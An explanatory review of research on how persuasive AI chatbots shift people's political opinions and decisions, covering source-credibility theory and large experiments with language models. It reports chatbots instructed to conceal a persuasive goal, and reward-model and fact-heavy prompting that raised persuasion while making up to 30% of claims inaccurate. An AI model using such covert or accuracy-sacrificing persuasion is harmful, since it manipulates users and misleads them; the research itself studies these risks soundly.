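# How persuasive AI outputs change the decisions of policymakers and users

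## How persuasion is measured and why a source is believed

AI persuasion is the influence that the outputs of artificial intelligence systems have on what people believe and do. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text, and most people use them as chatbots. A chatbot that summarises a tax proposal for a voter, recommends a ruling on a benefit claim to a caseworker or drafts a minister's briefing can change what that person does next, even if nobody intended it to.

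*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. Most of their messages ask for information or practical guidance, and 30% relate to paid work.

Social psychologists have studied persuasion between people for about as long as their discipline has existed, and researchers who study chatbots now use many of their methods and theories. In early experiments with language models, participants read a paragraph that a model had written. In more recent ones, they talk with the model over several turns about politics, conspiracy theories, purchases or gifts to charity. It is easier to measure how much participants change their views or decisions than to establish why. A message may work because its arguments are good, because its source seems expert, or because the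 source seems to want what the listener wants. The reason matters in practice because a label or warning changes what people think of the source without changing the arguments.

### Persuasion, advice and manipulation

In everyday speech, "persuasion" covers nearly any influence through words. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term almost as broadly, to include manipulation. A narrower sense is more useful here. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuading people as giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject. Ethicists call this rational persuasion, and it uses relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence.

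Advice is a recommendation, such as to approve a claim, take a tablet or vote no. It may come with reasons, but a listener can follow it without them, relying only on trust in the advisor. Psychologists study advice with the judge-advisor system, in which one person (the judge) makes a decision after hearing what an advisor thinks. Jones and colleagues ran a version with chatbots. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. Every question had a correct answer, so the researchers could tell when a participant was right to follow the advisor. Experiments on political opinion usually have no correct answers to check against. If a voter moves ten points towards supporting a higher minimum wage, researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether she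 moved towards the truth.

Manipulation is harder to define. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) defines it as intentional and covert, with the manipulator looking for weak points in someone's decision-making and exploiting them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) emphasizes the deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and human autonomy. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) shows that an older test, whether the influence bypasses rationality, errs in both directions. The test fits a chatbot that makes people feel guilty so they will donate, but it misses charm and peer pressure, which can manipulate people without obviously bypassing their reason. It also catches innocent cases, because people accept testimony without consciously reasoning about it, and relying on a rule of thumb is rational as long as the rule tends to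 track the truth.

It seems best to use "manipulation" only for influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and to ask in each case which of these happened. A busy official has not been manipulated just because they took an expert's word.

Many experiments fall close to the border between rational persuasion and manipulation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers instructed the model to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that this was its purpose. Every argument in those conversations may have been sound, but rational persuasion, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes it, also requires transparent goals. The measured result of such a study therefore combines the effect of the arguments with any effect of the concealment. A persuader can also lead people into a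 harmful choice with true statements if they have no access to the rest of the evidence.

### The standard experiment

Most studies of AI persuasion share one design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, often from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Researchers randomly assign them to a treatment group, which reads a message or talks to a chatbot that argues for one side, or to a control group, which does something else. Then everyone rates the statement again. In the more careful studies, researchers ask again weeks later.

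Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups alike on average in their politics, patience and mood, so a difference afterwards comes from either the treatment or chance. The persuasive effect is the average change in opinion or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, measured against the control group. In an invented example, eight people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre".

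| Conversation | Ratings before | Average | Ratings after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot argues for the charge | 20, 30, 40, 90 | 45 | 32, 42, 48, 98 | 55 |
| A chatbot discusses recycling | 25, 30, 35, 90 | 45 | 27, 32, 38, 91 | 47 |

People who heard the case for the charge rose by 10 points. But people who chatted about recycling rose by 2, perhaps because the first questionnaire had set them thinking. The persuasive effect is therefore 8 points. (With eight people it would also be meaningless, since one participant in a good mood could produce it, which is why real studies recruit hundreds or thousands.)

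The recycling chat is an active control, an activity much like the treatment but without the persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used this kind of control: participants talked to the model through the same interface about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. A study for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a looser control, in which participants watched an unrelated video or, in one part of the study, could look at a blank page instead. The chatbot's measured effect in such a design includes any effect of typing to a machine for several minutes, regardless of what the chatbot writes. The same study also compared chatbots with a human advocate in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. A lead for the chatbot there would show that a conversation persuaded more than a short clip,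 and shouldn't be taken as evidence that machines are more persuasive than humans.

Within the treatment group, researchers can vary the prompt or the model, depending on their question. The prompt is the written instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. One way to change a model is post-training, which is further training of a finished language model to make it behave in a chosen way. AI companies use it to shape how their chatbots respond, and anyone with the means can use it for other purposes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models, including some post-trained to be persuasive.

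Studies report persuasion in different units, and a result in one unit can't be converted into another without further information. A rise of eight points on an attitude scale means that the average rating went up by eight. If the outcome is a yes or no, such as signing a petition, a rise of 8 percentage points means that eight more people in every hundred signed. Some papers use neither unit. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* standardises its attitude measures by dividing each person's change by the spread of opinion (the standard deviation) before treatment. If that spread were 20 points, a change of 8 would become 0.4.

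A shift in opinion does not always change a decision. Suppose that each of the eight people votes for the charge if their rating is above 50. In both groups, one person in four would have voted for it beforehand and one in four would vote for it afterwards, so an 8-point effect on opinion has no effect on the vote. But in a town where everyone's rating is 48, a 3-point rise would flip every vote. A reader can therefore learn little about decisions from an average without also knowing how the ratings are distributed and where the threshold is.

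Even people who want to act don't always do so. Signing a petition takes a click, donating takes money, and an official's decision has to get past colleagues, budgets and party managers before it takes effect. Simon thinks that persuading someone is the easy part and that getting their attention comes first, a step experiments skip by paying people to use the chatbot. Researchers who care about behaviour have to measure it directly, as the petition study did by recording signatures and donations separately from attitudes.

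### One article under two names

Jones and colleagues complain that experiments with language models have mostly ignored trust in the persuader. Participants typically talk to an anonymous chatbot once, for a few minutes. Researchers have studied trust in human persuaders for much longer, and much of that work goes back to one experiment at Yale.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students a booklet of four articles on disputed questions. The topics were the continued sale of antihistamines without a prescription, whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built, a steel shortage, and the future of cinemas in the age of television. Each article had a version for and a version against, with much the same facts in both, and each version was attributed to either of two sources. Some students read the submarine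 article as the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read the same words as the work of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In an earlier questionnaire, nearly 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*.

The researchers went to some trouble to hide the purpose. They presented the first questionnaire as a general opinion survey, buried the relevant questions among others, and waited five days. Then the senior experimenter arrived as a guest lecturer and handed out the booklets as material for a talk. (Online experiments often ask the same question twice in one sitting, and a participant can guess what the researcher hopes to see.)

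Students learned about the same amount whether an article supposedly came from a trusted or a distrusted source, answering an average of 3.36 and 3.26 of four factual questions correctly. But trusted sources changed more opinions. The share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which one moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students' judgments of the same reasoning also varied with their prior opinion and the source. When they already agreed with an article and trusted its source, 71.7% thought the facts justified its conclusion, compared with 36.7% when they did not already agree and the source was a distrusted one.

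Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points to roughly 12%, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4 points to roughly 14%. Hovland had earlier named this late rise the sleeper effect. According to the 1951 paper, students learned the content even when they distrusted the source, but distrust kept them from accepting it, and this resistance faded faster than their memory of the arguments. This could happen even if they still remembered the source, as long as they no longer thought of it along with the claim.

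Hovland and Weiss's study is small given how much is concluded from it. Its main results come from 61 students who were present on all three occasions. The difference between the trusted and distrusted sources was huge for the submarine article (36% against zero) but slightly reversed for the cinema article, where a film gossip columnist did better than *Fortune* magazine. Because there was no neutral source, we cannot tell from the data whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it, though Hovland and Weiss favoured the second explanation.

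The students also rated sources only for trustworthiness, which is a more serious gap for this report. Source credibility, which is how far people believe a statement because of who makes it, has at least two parts. Perceived expertise is the belief that a source knows the matter and tends to be right about it. Perceived shared interests is the belief that a source wants what the listener wants and so has no motive to mislead. The Yale experiment varied both at once, since Oppenheimer presumably knew more about reactors than the editors of *Pravda* and also had less reason to mislead an American.

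### When people weigh arguments and when they go by cues

In the decades after the Yale study, expert sources raised agreement in some experiments, made no difference in others and lowered it in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) offered a way to make sense of these results in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot examine every message closely. How hard someone thinks about a message's arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call elaboration, depends on motivation and ability. Personal stakes and a sense of responsibility raise motivation. Knowledge of the subject raises ability, and distraction lowers it.

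In the elaboration likelihood model, people who are both motivated and able to think about a message take the central route and judge it by its arguments. People who lack either motivation or ability take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, such as an expert or likeable source. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. A citizen on the central route reads about it, consults a tax attorney and reworks her own return under the new rules. A citizen on the peripheral route favours it because he trusts the Secretary. The model's main prediction is that the more closely people examine the arguments, the less cues matter, and vice versa. Attitudes that people reach by weighing arguments should also last longer, hold up better against counter-arguments and predict behaviour better.

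In this model, however, arguments can also persuade people who don't weigh them. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. Smokers over fifty who worry about tar may weigh the reasons, while teenagers who don't smoke may simply be impressed that there are twenty. A chatbot's answer full of figures could work in either way, so its information density (the number of checkable factual claims in it) is not enough to tell which route a reader took. Thinking hard doesn't guarantee fairness either, because someone who feels threatened by one possible conclusion may put all their effort into defending the other.

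This flexibility is also the model's weakness. An expert's name can act as a cue, as a reason, or as a signal that the message deserves attention, so researchers can fit almost any result to the model after the fact. The model makes definite predictions only when researchers fix or measure motivation and ability in advance. The best-known similar model, Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly's heuristic-systematic model, does not provide a real check on it because, as Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) point out, it also assumes two qualitatively different routes.

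### What the speaker knows and what the speaker wants

Political scientists and economists ask what the speaker stands to gain. Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, sets out the model that he and Mathew McCubbins published in a 1998 book of that name. A listener has to choose between two options, such as a new law and the existing one. A speaker tells her that the new law is "better" or "worse" for her, and may lie. She assigns a probability to each of three things: that the new law is better for her (*b*), that the speaker has interests in common with her (*c*), and that the speaker has private knowledge of the matter (*k*).

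Lupia and McCubbins look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that neither party gains by departing from. Only one kind of equilibrium conveys information while words keep their ordinary meaning. In it, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if the two parties have common interests and lies if their interests conflict, and the listener believes what she hears. This equilibrium can exist only if *c* is greater than 0.5 and *k* is greater than zero.

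If the speaker certainly knows the answer, a friendly one says "better" when the law is better and a hostile one says it when the law is worse. The word therefore favours the law by *c* to 1 − *c*. At *c* = 0.5 those odds are even and the listener learns nothing from the word, which is why the threshold is one-half. These are minimum conditions, though. Whether a credible speaker changes the decision also depends on how far the listener already leaned one way and on what she would gain or lose.

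In this model, neither perceived expertise nor perceived shared interests is persuasive on its own. But a listener can still believe a speaker whose character she doubts if there is a penalty for lying or a good enough chance that somebody will verify the statement.

Lupia and McCubbins tested this in a laboratory with coin tosses. A "voter" earned a dollar for each correct prediction, and an "advisor" told the voter heads or tails. Hidden die rolls determined what the advisor knew and whether he earned money when the voter was right. They also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 people about spending on prisons. Most respondents heard that a talk-show host, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending, while a fifth heard about no host. The host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concludes that these two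 perceptions are fundamental and that shared ideology works through them. That may be right, but the survey randomized only which host people heard about, not their opinion of him. People who already liked Limbaugh's view of prisons may have rated him as knowledgeable for that reason.

In the model, listeners believe a speaker based on how they perceive his knowledge and motives, and those perceptions can be wrong. A listener who lacks information of her own chooses well only if they are correct. Lupia also applies the argument to legislators, who face hundreds or thousands of bills, leave the fact-finding to committees and staff, and use some shortcut to decide on most bills. That is a reason to expect the theory to apply to officials as well as voters, although neither of these experiments tested it on officials.

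Behind this work stands an older result on cheap talk, which is communication that costs the speaker nothing, commits him to nothing and cannot be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then acts in a way that affects both. Here the receiver knows how far the sender's wishes differ from her own. In equilibrium the sender does not report what he has observed. He reports only which of several ranges it falls into. (The original proof contained errors, and Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

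An invented example shows why a source whose aims differ from the listener's may be believed only in broad terms. Suppose the right level of spending on flood defences is somewhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A minister wants to spend exactly the right amount. Her adviser knows the figure but always wants her to spend 10 more. For each of them, the loss is the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount they want. If the minister took exact figures at face value, the adviser would inflate them, and she would learn to discount them. He can credibly tell her only whether the figure is "low" (under 30) or "high" (over 30), and she then spends 15 or 65, the middle of each range. He has no reason to lie at the boundary, because when the right figure is 30 he wants 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65. If he wanted only 1 more than the minister, he could credibly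 distinguish up to seven ranges. If he wanted at least 25 more, he could not credibly distinguish any, and she would do as well not to ask him.

Crawford and Sobel show that communication is, in a sense they define, more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. A known, modest conflict of interest makes advice less precise but not worthless, a less severe effect than the cut-off in Lupia and McCubbins's model.

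### A worked example

Bayesian accounts of testimony treat a source's statement as evidence, like a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have developed such models, as have the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris. The following illustration uses made-up numbers and simplifies a good deal.

A chatbot recommends a policy. With probability *a* it serves the listener's interests, and then it judges correctly with probability *q* whether the policy is good. Otherwise it recommends the policy regardless, like a salesman. If the policy is good, the chance of hearing a recommendation is *aq* + (1 − *a*). If the policy is bad, the chance is *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*). What the recommendation is worth as evidence is the first of these divided by the second, the likelihood ratio:

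(*aq* + (1 − *a*)) / (*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*))

Under Bayes' rule, the listener's new odds are her prior odds multiplied by this ratio. In this example, she starts with a belief of 0.30 that the policy is good, which is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and the source is right nine times in ten (*q* = 0.9). If she is sure that the source shares her interests (*a* = 1), the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so her odds become 3.86 and her belief rises to 0.79. If she thinks there is an even chance that it is a salesman (*a* = 0.5), the ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73, and her belief rises only to 0.43.

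| Chance of shared interests (*a*) | Likelihood ratio at *q* = 0.9 | Belief afterwards | Highest possible ratio (*q* = 1) | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.79 | no limit | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.79 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 2.85 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

Greater expertise cannot make up for distrust of a source's motives. For a given *a*, the ratio is highest at *q* = 1, where it equals 1/(1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.5, replacing a good expert with an infallible one raises belief from 0.43 to 0.46. If the listener instead came to trust the good expert's motives more, with *a* rising from 0.5 to 0.75, belief would rise to 0.55. Expertise is still necessary, because at *q* = 0.5 the source is guessing and the ratio is 1 whatever its motives.

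When a source recommends *against* the policy, the listener learns that it isn't a salesman, because a salesman never does that. The advice then has its full weight at any value of *a* above zero, and her belief falls from 0.30 to about 0.05. Petty and Cacioppo mention that people use this reasoning as a shortcut, giving credit to speakers who seem to argue against their own interests.

The example also shows that the effect of distrust depends on what an untrustworthy source does. Here it always recommends the policy, and its recommendation still carries a little weight at *a* = 0.5. In the model of Lupia and McCubbins, the hostile speaker lies, and the same doubt about motives makes his statement worthless as evidence. How far distrust of an AI system should reduce belief therefore depends on whether people suspect it of recommending things regardless of merit or of lying to work against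 their interests.

So far this section has covered recommendations given without evidence. A reason that the listener can check persuades her whatever its source. Suppose the chatbot points her to a published audit, she reads it, and she judges its findings four times as likely if the policy is good as if it is bad. The audit alone raises her probability that the policy is good from 0.30 to 0.63, and it would do so even if she knew for certain that the chatbot worked for the other side. But a partisan source will choose which audits to mention, so a listener who updates on each true item without allowing for that selection can still reach the wrong conclusion. And a fact that she could check but doesn't is only another assertion, so its weight again depends on who the source is.

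Real listeners do not calculate like this, and researchers have named the errors they make with advice from machines. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when the person's own evidence should have led them to reject it. A caseworker shows it if she accepts the software's finding that a claimant has no income even though she has the claimant's payslip in front of her. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice more readily than the same advice from a person. Studies have also found the opposite, called algorithm appreciation, so neither is a fixed human trait. To prove automation bias, an experimenter must show that the person had evidence against the advice, because heavy reliance on a machine is not proof by itself.

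### What the models predict for AI sources

These accounts lead to different expectations when the speaker is an AI system. Based on the Yale results, the same text should be more persuasive under a trusted name than under a distrusted one, although readers should learn its contents equally well under both. The difference in persuasion should shrink within weeks unless something reminds readers of the source. If this holds for chatbots, a study that measures opinion right after the conversation will overstate how much lasting protection a warning gives.

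Petty and Cacioppo would expect labels to matter most to people who don't care about an issue or can't follow it, and least to a specialist working carefully in her own field. But a person's circumstances at the time matter more than her job title. A senior official with two hundred pages to read in a morning has plenty of motivation but little ability, in their model's terms, to think the arguments through, so she would probably rely on cues like anybody else. Under the same model, opinions that people change by thinking through a chatbot's arguments should last longer than opinions they change because the chatbot seemed authoritative.

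Lupia and McCubbins's model implies that an expert label should fail when people doubt that the system is on their side. It isn't obvious what "on their side" means for a chatbot, since most users probably don't think it has interests of its own. They may instead consider the company or government that runs it, in which case institutional trust (confidence in the body behind a source) takes the place of the speaker's character in the original model. Disclosure of intent (telling people that a chatbot has instructions to change their minds) should sharply reduce its influence, as should signs that it comes from a rival party or country. A credible check on its statements should restore some of that influence.

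The Bayesian account matches Lupia and McCubbins's on labels when the system only recommends. The two differ when the system gives reasons that people can judge for themselves, because on the Bayesian account a label should then make little difference. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an early result consistent with this. A Chinese label lowered Americans' trust in a chatbot's intentions but left its persuasive effect about the same. Those participants had three rounds of argument to judge, and the same label might matter a great deal to an official who receives only a one-line recommendation.

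## What made chatbots persuasive in a British study of 707 political issues

If a Chinese label hardly made a chatbot less persuasive, its arguments probably did much of the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot's arguments work. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. *Science* published the results in December 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total but only 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once.

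Participants first passed a short writing test and read a consent form, which mentioned that they might talk to an AI. They then rated three statements about one political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them of a particular stance. Participants had to stay in the conversation for at least two turns to get their fixed fee and could continue for up to ten. On average, they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes.

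The 707 issues came partly from the website of the polling company YouGov and partly from GPT-4o, which wrote equal numbers of liberal and conservative stances on the main areas of British politics. With so many issues, the results are unlikely to depend on one or two unusual topics.

The researchers randomised the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal data, so they could estimate how much each contributed to persuasion. They also gave some participants a 200-word text to read instead of a conversation.

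| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Persuasive effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model added to open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
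| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a text it wrote | 3.60 | 6.9 |

### Size and training

The largest models in the study took more than 10,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Persuasiveness rose steadily with size among the open models, all of which the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among commercial models, which companies post-train using undisclosed methods, ten times more computation added only 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily be zero.

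The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is thought to be much larger. OpenAI's changes between the two versions increased persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points that the study's trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This had no clear effect on persuasion. The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores the chatbot's replies. The researchers built it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot produced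 at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. But the reward model's average gain was about a third for the Llama models and about 6% for the commercial ones. The researchers suspect that commercial models produce such similar replies that picking the best one gains little.

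The reward model made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive chatbots and get around the safeguards of large companies. This is plausible, but their own method was not that cheap, because the reward model was a commercial model trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone copying the method would need similar data or a reward model that someone else had already trained.

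### Instructions, personal data and conversation

The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from research on political persuasion, such as telling stories, pointing out that other people agree, or moral reframing, which means defending a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. Instructions to present a lot of facts and evidence were the most effective. They moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the simplest instructions.

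Chatbots told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing were less persuasive than those given the simplest instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing. Both techniques come from research on human persuaders and may still work for humans. Deep canvassing may have done worse with chatbots because being listened to doesn't mean much to people who don't think the machine cares.

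Many people have worried more about persuasion that uses personal data than about persuasion that uses facts. After the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claims that it had swayed voters with microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individuals or small groups. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* says most scholars are convinced that microtargeting is powerful, but gives the main objection, that tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message.

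Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the chatbot saw the participant's first rating and written explanation. In the other two, the researchers trained either the chatbot or the reward model on conversations that came with these and further details, including age, education, party and trust in AI. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. (This only measures the value of knowing things about someone in advance. Any chatbot in a conversation can adapt to what the person types.)

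The gain from personalisation is so small that most earlier studies would have missed it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which is compatible with a gain of half a point. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the British results. In the British experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a text from the same model, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Those experiments were much larger, so their estimate probably deserves more weight, at least for long conversations about British politics.

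### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think that information density explains much of this pattern. To measure this, they had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect).

Of the eight sets of instructions, those that led chatbots to make more claims also tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all the experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness that the researchers could explain, and for 75% among commercial models.

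However, this evidence is indirect, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots' instructions, not the number of claims they made. A chatbot instructed to use facts may also write longer messages or sound more confident. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

The reward model raised the number of claims in Llama's conversations by 1.15. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added about 0.35 points of persuasion, but persuasion rose by 2.32 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have picked replies with better claims, or replies that were clearer or friendlier.

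Counting claims also can't show whether participants weighed them or were just impressed by how many there were. Persuasion was higher in conditions where people said they had learned more, which favours the first explanation but doesn't establish it. If the number of claims does matter, chatbots have an advantage over people, who can't recall 25 relevant facts in nine minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests chatbots against champion debaters.

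### Three elections and a ban on facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the role of facts more directly by removing them in two of their experiments on national elections. Their paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, appeared in *Nature* in the same month as the British study. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, on the 2024 contest between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, they exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was told to be respectful, keep to the facts and tailor its arguments to the participant's political preferences. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

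Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100. The results below are the differences in ratings between people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate and people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved opinion by about half that difference, so these results are not directly comparable with those from the British study.

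| Election | Participants | Gap with standard chatbot (points) | Gap when chatbot could not use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Without facts and evidence, the chatbots lost more than half of their effect in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland. In Poland, a chatbot that did not personalise its arguments had an effect 1.6 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

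The American effect is much smaller than the other two. One reason may be that Americans already knew a lot about Harris and Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information persuaded voters more when they knew less about the candidate. Lin and colleagues' experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalised some psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Among people without an extreme opinion, the gap between those who heard the case for the measure and those who heard the case against it was 22.7 points. Strong opponents who heard the case for it moved 14.8 points in its favour compared with a control group. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the groups were small, with only 99 strong opponents. Opinions about cannabis hardly changed, which suggests that participants weren't just becoming more favourable to drugs in general.

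The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. In the United States, 3.1 percentage points more people intended to vote for Harris after talking to her chatbot than after talking to Trump's, and 2.2 points more intended to vote for Trump after talking to his chatbot than after talking to hers. The corresponding gaps in Canada and Poland ranged from about 6 to 10 points. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. However, participants in these experiments reported their intentions, and nobody checked how they voted.

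In the American experiment, chatbots changed participants' preferences mainly when arguing against the candidate the participant supported. Participants became slightly more likely to vote when the chatbot argued for their candidate.

Trust may still have mattered. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, people's general trust in AI before the conversation was the strongest predictor of how far their views moved, and more trusting people moved further. The researchers did not randomise trust, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways, so this only suggests that the chatbot's facts were more persuasive to people who were inclined to believe it.

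### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tests seven newer models, the latest from autumn 2025, on two American issues: a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. It measures persuasion by the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. In the first of its two experiments, chatbots raised that share by 20.3 percentage points on tuition, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign advertisement, and by 13.6 points on the minimum wage, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement.

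The results confirm that current chatbots can change political opinions, and that some companies' models do so more effectively than others. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least in both experiments.

But when the study reused the exact instruction to use facts from the British experiments, it made no difference on average to how persuasive the newer models were. The instruction gave Claude and Grok gains that were small compared with the uncertainty, and it made GPT models less persuasive. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 percentage points when it was simply told to persuade and 11.0 when it was told to use facts, and GPT-4.1 showed a smaller drop.

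One explanation is that newer models use plenty of facts anyway, so the instruction mostly pushes out other useful strategies. Without it, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest actions such as calling a state representative. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies, suggesting actions was the one most closely linked to opinion change. Using sources and numbers had no clear link to opinion change, and participants changed their opinions less in conversations where the chatbot challenged or rebutted them. Lin and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with facts among the best predictors of success and calls to vote less persuasive.

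Neither set of ratings settles the matter, because a chatbot adjusts to the person it is talking to. It might suggest calling a representative only once someone has started to agree, and it might argue more with someone who resists. The experimental results are stronger evidence and easier to reconcile. Removing facts made chatbots much less persuasive in Canada and Poland, while asking for more facts made some models more persuasive and others less. Chatbots therefore seem to need some facts to persuade, but beyond a certain point more may not help. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* suggests that a ban on facts might make a chatbot worse at conversation, in which case Lin and colleagues' result would exaggerate the importance of facts.

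### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had another version of GPT-4o, with web search, rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of messages, and their scores agreed well with the model's.

Accuracy fell in several of the conditions where persuasion rose. When the models were told to use facts, the share of their claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in the second experiment. The newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The reward model lowered the accuracy of Llama's claims by 2.2 points.

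The researchers also estimated the effect of using every effective method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade best, selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and measured how far opinions actually moved. The average change was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots in these conversations made an average of 22.5 claims, of which nearly seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

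However, greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning made claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without any loss of persuasion. The trade-off may therefore come from particular ways of increasing persuasion, especially those that lead a model to keep making claims after it has run out of well-supported ones.

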